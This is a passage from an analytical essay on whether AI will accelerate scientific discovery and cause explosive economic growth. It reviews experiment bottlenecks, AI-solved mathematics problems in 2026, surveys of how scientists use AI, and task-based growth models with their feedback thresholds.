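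Simulation could remove whole rounds of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to replace many physical experiments in biochemistry, materials science and the study of how drugs move through the body. This should work best where scientists already know the underlying rules and the calculation is the hard part. A simulation can't show which of two theories of particle physics is true, because it has to assume one of them.

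AI could also learn more from old experiments, but *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that publication delays and selective reporting keep much of the evidence from reaching AI systems. An AI that read every published paper would still miss many failed experiments, which are often the ones that would save a laboratory from repeating a mistake.

Some research would still require waiting. Amodei thinks AI-accelerated biology might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but that people may not know by then whether it has. Researchers could look for early signs of slower ageing in the blood or cells, but they would need many years of observation to be sure that those signs predict longer lives.

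Together, these replies give good reason to doubt that five is a general limit, but only weak reason to doubt that there is one. Cutting eight rounds to four, or even two, seems plausible with much better planning and more equipment. Speeding up the same project a hundredfold would leave just over five weeks for everything, less than half the length of a single experiment, so the project would need a faster kind of experiment or none at all. Amodei expects AI to find ways around such obstacles over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. The limit could therefore rise for years after superintelligence arrives, but each rise would depend on a new method that researchers had first tested in the old way.

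The number and length of the rounds vary by technology, which is a reason to estimate them separately for each one. Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then working out how long development would take. One precedent for this kind of analysis is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, made 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed only that such rockets were possible, and didn't estimate how many would fail during development.

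### Faster AI without faster science

An intelligence explosion might mainly improve the narrow capabilities that AI research needs. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only these capabilities feed back into AI research, and most other work requires broader ones.

Better algorithms raise both, but perhaps by different amounts. Call the percentage rise in broad capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency the pass-through. Efficiency accelerates if the total strength of the feedback loops is above 1, as before. For broad capability to accelerate too,

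total strength of the loops + change in the pass-through > 1

where the change is the percentage by which the pass-through rises or falls for each 1% rise in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call it a superelasticity.

Suppose the loops have a strength of 1.2, and the pass-through falls by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The sum of 1.2 and −0.3 is 0.9, so AI research accelerates while improvement in broad capability slows down. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is improving four times as fast as at the start. But the pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its initial value, so broad capability is improving half as fast as at the start.

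The most likely cause is a lack of data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and an AI can test a new algorithm immediately and learn from the result. Chan and colleagues note that in biology, AI may have to learn from real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. Other jobs might need millions of examples each, which could take years or decades to collect. But Forethought argues that AI could learn to manage with less data, in which case the pass-through need not fall. Nobody has measured the pass-through, so the narrow case is possible, but its likelihood is unknown.

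Even a narrow acceleration would probably reach some fields outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect that it could include much of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly distinguishes mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where the whole research process can stay inside a computer, from other sciences, which would run short of physical evidence and validation. Among the experimental sciences, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are rare.

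MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the slowest fields don't hold back average progress, so the world could make a century of progress in a decade with no advance at all in medicine or high-energy physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. They are right about the average, but a technological singularity requires acceleration across many fields, so a decade with a century's worth of theorems and software but no new medicines would not be one.

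## What has AI done so far to the pace of discovery?

AI has greatly sped up mathematics since mid-2026 but has changed the experimental sciences much less. Scientists who use AI say it saves them several hours a week, but many also report a growing backlog of untested ideas.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many were solved in each period. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in six months of 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any one of those earlier years was four. The 2026 rate is 16 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the earlier average.

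An older estimate, made with a different list, gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* traced conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half were still open 100 years after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 21 problems from a list of 100 in 34 years, and would take about 56 years to solve 32. AI Impacts warns that several biases probably distort its estimate, but no plausible correction would reduce 56 years to six months.

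The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

Counting mentions measures attention more than importance, and it gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as any other problem on the list. But it has the advantage that many able people have already tried the most-discussed problems, so it is hard to argue that AI succeeded only because nobody else had bothered.

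A ranking by importance also shows a large change. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by asking AI models to compare them in pairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found 90 of those 500 among the results OpenAI released on a single day in October.

The counts don't support the idea that AI has done well mainly by finding counterexamples, even though a computer can search for them and one is enough to refute a general claim. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and his colleagues found almost the same share for AI, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

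### Old ingredients and new ideas

In theoretical computer science, AI has combined old results and invented new constructions. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had barely improved on it. Many researchers assumed that no method could do much better, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that assumption with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. The same technique finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in about *n*^2.9995 steps instead of *n*³. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

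The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses an identity published in 1981. The main results connecting this kind of calculation to 3SUM and shortest routes had been published by 2020, so the identity, the method and these results had all been available for about six years before Claude combined them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

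The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of OpenAI's October release, looks more original. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. It says that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows how to do it quickly in general. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of writing information with built-in redundancy. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) reports that before the end of the month an OpenAI model had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow some calculations must be.

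### A lasting acceleration, or a stock running down?

The mathematician Terence Tao thinks good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026). If so, the problems solved in the second half of 2026 came from a backlog that had built up over a century or more, and the pace will fall once that backlog runs down.

Counts of solved famous problems can't settle how much AI has changed the pace of discovery, because a fixed list runs out. At most 68 of djbinder's 100 problems are still open. If 32 more were solved every six months, none would be left after about 13 months, and the count of new solutions would drop to zero even if mathematics as a whole were still speeding up.

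Less famous problems are plentiful. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* lists enough to supply AI systems for some time, and mathematicians can always pose more. But problems whose solutions teach people something are scarce. Tao also worries that mathematicians may keep promising ideas to themselves, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

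OpenAI's results suggest that the stock of unsolved problems may fall in steps. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), Willison reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. He noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. For the October release, Leech and colleagues report about 4,000 problems tried and 372 results, of which 63% are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. They put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the true cost per result was about 11 times that, which is still cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

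The October model left more than 3,600 problems unsolved. Running it again on the same problems would probably yield fewer results, since it had already found the easiest ones. A better model could then solve another batch. If mathematics now advances this way, with each new model solving one batch, its pace depends on how fast AI improves, and it will accelerate only if AI progress does too.

Progress in mathematics could also speed up further progress, because theorems are used to prove other theorems. The new 3SUM technique immediately gave faster methods for many related problems, including one that biologists use to compare the structures of RNA molecules. But people have to understand a technique before they can use it. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. Three weeks later, after studying it with Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and several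 other experts, she was giving talks on it. That is quick for one proof, but only a limited number of experts are available to work through hundreds of others. AI systems might build on one another's proofs without waiting for people to understand them.

The best evidence of lasting acceleration would be that problems posed after 2026 are also solved much faster than problems used to be, with the help of results from 2026. Six months of counts is too short a record to show this, but it is enough to rule out the view that AI only repeats known mathematics.

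### More ideas than experiments

The experimental sciences have no equivalent of a list of open problems, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half said they used AI every day, and on average they reported that it saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, seven hours is enough to do about a fifth more work, which is useful but tiny compared with the change in mathematics.

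Much of the extra work may be waiting for experiments. In the survey, 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow even while it runs more experiments. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a year and test all of them. With AI it has 40 ideas and tests 25. Its backlog grows by 15 ideas a year, although it is running a quarter more experiments. Whether it makes more discoveries depends on whether AI also helps it choose the best 25 of the 40. The survey evidence on this is mixed, because scientists reported more insights from other fields but also a tilt towards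 safer questions.

Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. In mathematics, a computer can check the results, as it did for the main results on 3SUM, but a predicted protein function has to be tested in a living system.

These figures are scientists' own estimates, which may be as unreliable as those of the programmers in METR's experiment. Hall adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI more often than the average scientist.

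Records of how scientists use AI support the same conclusion. Economists classified about 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which they rated as the most important parts of research, and hardly at all for most physical tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's data, with reading and writing making up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this doesn't show that it already has.

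Anthropic's economists also estimated how much AI could raise research output in statistics and computer science, which depend little on laboratories. They put the gain at about twofold with AI's current abilities and at most 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. They present both figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions. In Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory, a 16-fold limit would mean that a quarter of spending still went to work AI couldn't do.

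### Drugs, materials and automated laboratories

People have expected AI to transform drug discovery for years, but Hall writes that the recent advances in mathematics have not led to "anything like the same acceleration" there or in experimental biology. AI has still made some steps far easier. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is one of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models that Codreanu and his colleagues catalogued, in fields from biology to materials science. Such a model can propose a molecule or a crystal very quickly, but a chemist still has to make it and find out what it does.

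Automated laboratories could in principle remove this obstacle by having robots run the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation so far covers only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and is much harder for work with animals. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers. The range of experiments that robots can do may therefore matter more for now than their speed.

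AI could speed up drug design, shorten trials or raise the share of drugs that succeed. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test. If AI cuts the design time to one year, patients get the drug after nine years instead of 12. If AI instead doubles the share of drugs that pass their trials, the same number of trials produces twice as many medicines, although each takes as long as before. Reports of a molecule designed in record time concern only design speed, which matters least in this example.

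The success rate also takes the longest to measure. If one drug in ten normally gets through trials and AI raised that to two in ten, researchers would need results for about 85 AI-designed drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test. If trials last eight years, drugs that entered them in 2025 would not have results until 2033. A few early successes or failures can't show whether AI has made drug development more productive, and the lack of a surge in new medicines by 2026 is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

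### What should count as progress?

The same year can look like a revolution or like business as usual, depending on the measure.

| Measure | How it can rise without faster progress | How it can miss faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | AI makes papers cheaper to write | It treats a major discovery like a minor one |
| Solved problems | Easy problems count as much as hard ones | Fixed lists run out |
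| Patents | Companies file more patents for smaller advances | Many theorems and methods never lead to a patent |
| Usable products | Companies release minor variants | Products can arrive years after the discovery |

Paper counts have become the least reliable of these measures. AI has caused a massive rise in the number of papers submitted to journals and a significant fall in their quality, according to *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026). In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, those who used AI agents to write and run their analysis posted more working papers than those who didn't. But researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use the agents, and may already have been more productive.

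The number of solved problems is harder to inflate, but not impossible. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the website changed the status of 111 problems from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without the website recording it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another approach, in which mathematicians grade open problems by significance before AI attempts them.

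AI can also produce results that are correct but uninteresting. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude. Claude then found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until Schwartz worked with experts in each field to find questions they cared about.

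The mathematical results have so far contributed almost nothing to usable products, which are closest to what people mean by technological change. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1.6% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's October release, but he thought it a mistake to dwell on this because mathematical ideas eventually lead to advances in science and technology. Historically they have, but it has often taken decades, and a technological singularity would need that delay to shrink as well.

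None of these measures covers technology as a whole, and averaging across fields can be misleading. Suppose mathematics makes up 1% of all research and advances 100 times as fast as before, while the other 99% advances 1.2 times as fast. The average pace would more than double, even though most research had sped up only slightly.

### What each side should have expected

The surge in mathematics doesn't favour either side of the debate about superintelligence and research. People who think intelligence is the main limit on discovery should have expected it, and so should people who think experiments are the main limit, because mathematics doesn't need experiments.

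If intelligence is the main limit on discovery in the experimental sciences, the backlog of untested ideas should grow for a while and then shrink, as AI gets better at choosing which ideas to test and each discovery takes fewer experiments. If experiments are the main limit, the backlog should keep growing, and the number of discoveries that survive testing should rise only about as fast as the capacity to test them.

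Up to the end of 2026, the record looks more like the second pattern. More scientists have seen their backlogs grow than shrink, and bottlenecks have moved towards physical work. But the first pattern also begins with growing backlogs, and scientists have mostly used AI for reading, writing and analysis. As Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, tasks that AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. The survey is therefore better evidence about today's AI than about Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in a decade, which assumes AI that can also plan and direct experiments.

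## Would faster invention make the economy grow explosively?

Economists' models allow explosive economic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the models differ on how much work machines must take over first. In models built around weak links, a few tasks that still need people can hold growth back for decades. AI doing about 13% of the work in every part of the economy can be enough in models built around feedback loops. No explosion has begun yet, as US productivity has grown at about its long-run average rate since 2019.

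### Infinite software and a 2% gain

If software became free and unlimited tomorrow, the United States would be only about 2% richer, according to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and people with unlimited software would still need food, houses and nurses.

Jones built an early model of this kind with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2017. It divides production into tasks that either people or machines do, and machines take over more of them on a fixed schedule. Growth can explode if AI takes over all production and all research, but until then the remaining tasks may hold it back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, developed the approach by letting machines improve and making the pace of automation depend on invention. Their formula for output is essentially

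*Y* = (sum over all tasks of *w*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *Y*ᵢ is how much of task *i* the economy completes, and *w*ᵢ is the task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, any task can be a weak link that limits total output.

With ten equally important tasks, a *σ* of 0.5 and 100 units of each task, output is 100. An infinite amount of one task raises output to 111. Infinite amounts of nine tasks raise it to 1,000, and output becomes infinite only when all ten are infinite.

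The gain from having unlimited amounts of some tasks depends on *s*, their share of all spending:

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| *σ* | Gain from unlimited software (*s* = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (*s* = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones's 2% therefore corresponds to a *σ* of 0.5. The value that he and Tonetti prefer, 0.3, makes the gain less than 1%.

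The last column covers everything a person could do remotely with a computer, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labour and a third of the economy. The 19% is low partly because the formula holds the amount of all other work constant. Half of the workforce would have nothing to do, and many would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory produces larger gains for the same reason.

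Either gain would happen only once. An extra 19% spread over ten years would lift growth from 2% a year to about 3.8%, and growth would then fall back to 2%.

A large advance in technology can also produce only a small gain in output. Unlimited software of every kind would be a remarkable achievement but would hardly raise GDP, the standard measure of total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that better health may matter more to people than extra growth. A technological singularity could therefore happen without explosive economic growth if the fields that advanced fastest made up a small part of spending.

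### How easily can one task replace another?

Jones and Tonetti based their *σ* of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, while more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the studies also include cases where a machine takes over a whole task, which the model counts separately.

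The history of computing supports a value below 1. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. But the share of US business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

This is good evidence about machines that can do only certain tasks, but much weaker evidence about how quickly machines will learn to do new ones, which matters more in the model. Better machines raised productivity mostly because people kept finding more tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, the US business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity.

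The data behind that calculation come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti then estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation actually happened half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations of future growth start from these figures, so their results are uncertain too.

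### A slow acceleration

In the simulations, new ideas make machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth accelerates in both main versions, but much faster in one than in the other.

The first version assumes that machines keep improving at the rate Jones and Tonetti found for US business as a whole. Annual growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady 2% growth. That figure was 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January draft and about 15% in slides from May, so revisions have changed this result little.

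In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. This is the fastest path, and the latest revision made it faster still:

| Year | Annual growth, March 2026 paper | Annual growth, May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (start) | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the March paper, income on this path becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper's dates already don't match what happened, since the US economy did not start growing at more than 4% a year in 2020. They make more sense as delays, counted from when machines everywhere begin improving the way computers do today. Growth would then take about ten years to reach 7% and 20 years to reach 13%.

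Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi):

Φ = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) × (*θ*L + *θ*K × *s*K/(1 − *s*K))

- *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Its value is a third, because ideas get harder to find.
- *θ*L and *θ*K are the percentages by which a 1% rise in ideas improves people and machines at their tasks. *θ*L is 0.5. *θ*K is 4.13 in the slow version and 9.96 in the fast one.
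- *s*K is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, about 0.36.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as it is in the fast version, where Φ is about 2.06. In the slow version Φ is about 0.95, so growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, though not until well after 2100.

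The 19% figure depends heavily on Φ. With a Φ of 0.90, the same formula gives 9%, and at 1 it has no upper limit. Jones and Tonetti give a rough way to calculate Φ directly from historical data, and using a *σ* of 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises the slow version's Φ to about 1.3. The history of US automation is therefore compatible with an eventual explosion even in their model. Their finding that weak links would make the acceleration slow is firmer.

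In the slow version, the very last tasks also matter little in the near term. The path looks the same for about 75 years whether machines can do everything or people always have to do 3% of tasks. Growth eventually explodes in the first case. In the second, it eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work.

### When feedback is strong enough

Jones and Tonetti put all ideas into a single stock, so a better algorithm counts the same as a better bulldozer. Davidson and colleagues separate research into sectors that feed one another. In their model, the amount of work AI can do depends on how efficient its software is, how good its chips are and how much money there is to buy them. Growth is explosive if

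*f*Y + *f*S/*β*S + *f*H/*β*H + *f*A/((1 − *α*)*β*A) > 1

- *f*Y, *f*S, *f*H and *f*A are the shares of the work that AI does in producing goods and services (Y), in software research (S), in hardware research (H) and in all other research (A).
- *β*S, *β*H and *β*A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each kind of research.
- *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − *α* is the share that goes to labour.

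Each term describes one route by which extra AI labour produces more AI labour. Suppose AI does half of all software research and *β*S is 1. A 1% rise in AI labour then adds 0.5% to software research, which eventually makes software 0.5% more efficient, so the same chips do 0.5% more work. The hardware term works the same way, through better chips.

In the other two terms, more AI labour raises output, either directly or by improving technology in general, and the extra output pays for more chips. Dividing by the labour share accounts for the extra factories and equipment that a richer economy builds, which raise output again. If the four terms add up to more than 1, each rise in AI labour leads to a larger one.

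The values of *β* are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other research. The first corresponds to returns to research effort of 1, and the last is Bloom and his colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy. With a labour share of 0.6, three cases look like this:

| Term | AI does 13.3% of all work | AI does all software research and nothing else | AI does all software research and 5% of everything else |
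|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.67 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If AI does the same share of work everywhere, the threshold for explosive growth is about 13%. Fully automating software research alone only just reaches that threshold. Adding a little automation elsewhere then makes a large difference, mostly through chips.

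Hardware supplies two-thirds of the total in the first case, so the 13% depends heavily on *β*H. The value of 0.2 reflects decades in which chips improved extremely quickly relative to the research that went into them. If chip research became as hard as software research, with a *β*H of 1, AI would have to do about 28% of all work to cross the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues use the case in the third column for their simulation, which reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. That timing depends as much on recent trends in AI progress as on the strength of the feedback loops, because the threshold doesn't determine when a singularity would occur.

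The condition also assumes that the work AI does stays just as important however abundant AI becomes, which is true only if *σ* is 1. With a lower *σ*, AI's effective share would fall as AI became more abundant, just as computers' share of income fell as they became cheap. If AI's effective share dropped from 13.3% to 10%, the total would fall from 1 to about 0.75 and growth would stop accelerating. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks exist, but find that they don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The two models are closer than their main results suggest, because growth in both depends on whether the automation of whatever remains scarce keeps pace with the growing abundance of AI.

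### Work that trains its own replacement

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) suggest that data could keep automation going. AI systems learn to do a job from records of people or machines doing it, and the more the economy produces, the more records there are. For example, a company that runs self-driving cars collects driving data that improve the next version.

This process is slow on its own. If the amount of capital stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes several times as long as the last. For instance, the share might be 40% after ten years, 20% after 40 years and 10% after 160. Machines may be able to do the remaining tasks, but firms have more profitable uses for them.

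The result changes if the economy can keep building machines. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite at a finite date. This holds even if *σ* is below 1, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Data accumulate without wearing out, and they both improve the machines and widen the range of tasks machines can do. Once machines do nearly everything, capital grows at the rate

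*s* × *A* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *A* is output per unit of capital and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. If *A* rises with the size of the economy, even slightly, growth keeps speeding up.

The proof does not establish when the infinity arrives. Suppose people invest 20% of output, capital wears out at 5% a year and *A* starts at 0.4, so capital grows by 3% a year. If each doubling of output raises *A* by 7%, capital is growing by 11% a year after ten doublings, but those doublings take more than a century. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against the view that weak links make an explosion impossible, but not against the view that an explosion is far away.

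Progress in one sector can even delay automation in others. Farboodi and colleagues consider a "core" of data-rich work, such as software, surrounded by a "periphery" where the core's data is of little use. As AI gets better at core tasks, investors earn more by putting their machines there, so the periphery is automated later. This offers an economic explanation for why AI has so far transformed mathematics but changed laboratory work much less.

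### How fast will machines take the remaining tasks?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but expect them to disappear sooner. By the ChatGPT estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people will do 14% in 2040. At 4% a year, the computer industry's rate, people will do a little under 10%. Both rates rise over time in the simulations, but neither version has machines doing nearly everything within a few years.

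The blogger Bayesian Investor expects explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will do for decades, such as comforting a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The blogger also expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% on Jones's fastest path. At 30%, output doubles every two years and eight months.

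On this view, the value of *σ* hardly matters, because it determines how much human tasks slow the economy, and soon there would be no essential human tasks left. This reads the model correctly, but the forecast also assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical work and that general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of the decade. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't be evidence against either assumption.

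Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the structure of the model, which he says contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes:

- Inventors could concentrate on bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, but the tasks that hold up everything else are the most profitable ones to automate.
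- AI research could have its own feedback loop, separate from other research.
- AI could count as a digital worker, whose numbers grow with investment, so that slow-growing human labour no longer sets the limit.
- AI could make research itself more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model takes its figures for research from the past.
- AI could help people with the tasks they still do. In the model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or has no effect on it.

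Davidson and colleagues' model includes the second of these, which accounts for much of the gap between six years and several decades. The last could matter most if some tasks always need people, because growth then eventually slows or rises to the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year, partly by introspection, but a nurse who works with a good AI assistant might improve much faster.

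The argument about incentives is weaker than it sounds, because high wages have given inventors a reason to automate nursing, teaching and building work for decades. The historical rate of automation already includes their efforts. Incentives would speed up automation now only if AI has made these tasks easier to automate, which is the point in dispute. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than modeling them.

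The two sides therefore disagree about *σ* and about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks. Economists who expect slow growth have the better evidence on *σ*, since cheap computing left most of the economy limited by shortages of other things. They have no comparable evidence on the speed of automation, because they estimate it from machines that could not learn new kinds of work. Their critics have good evidence that AI is learning computer tasks quickly, but little evidence yet about other tasks.

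### Nordhaus's tests and the latest figures

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking in ordinary economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) used "singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration of economic growth driven by computing and AI. The outcome in his model depends mainly on whether information can substitute for conventional inputs. If it can, cheaper computing should speed up productivity growth, and capital owners' share of income should rise towards 100%.

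Nordhaus found that the singularity was not near. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of his six tests, productivity growth was slowing, when an approaching singularity should have sped it up, and he put any singularity after 2100. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the tests with more indicators, including output growth and real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates before explosive growth starts.

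A steady capital share of income would not rule out a slow acceleration in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, growth can accelerate for more than a century while capital's share barely moves, because machines take over more tasks but each task they do becomes cheaper.

The productivity test is more direct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for output per hour in US businesses outside farming:

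| Period | Productivity growth, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the slowdown after 2007 that Nordhaus pointed to, and is now about equal to its average since 1947. This recovery does not look like the start of explosive growth.

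Productivity growth of 4.9% in the latest quarter was the highest since 2020, and it came entirely from higher output, since hours worked did not change. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, and that the growth in productivity may explain why employers were adding so few jobs. But quarterly figures are volatile. The rate for the previous quarter was 2.1%, and the previous peak, in 2020, came during the pandemic.

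Even the yearly figures are too rough to reveal a small effect. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the year, which the bureau raised to 2.4% a few weeks later. Jones and Tonetti cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over a decade. A revision like the bureau's would hide an effect that small. They also cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of Acemoglu's assumptions and got 0.7 points a year. An effect that large should become visible after several years, though economists would still have to separate it from other causes of growth.

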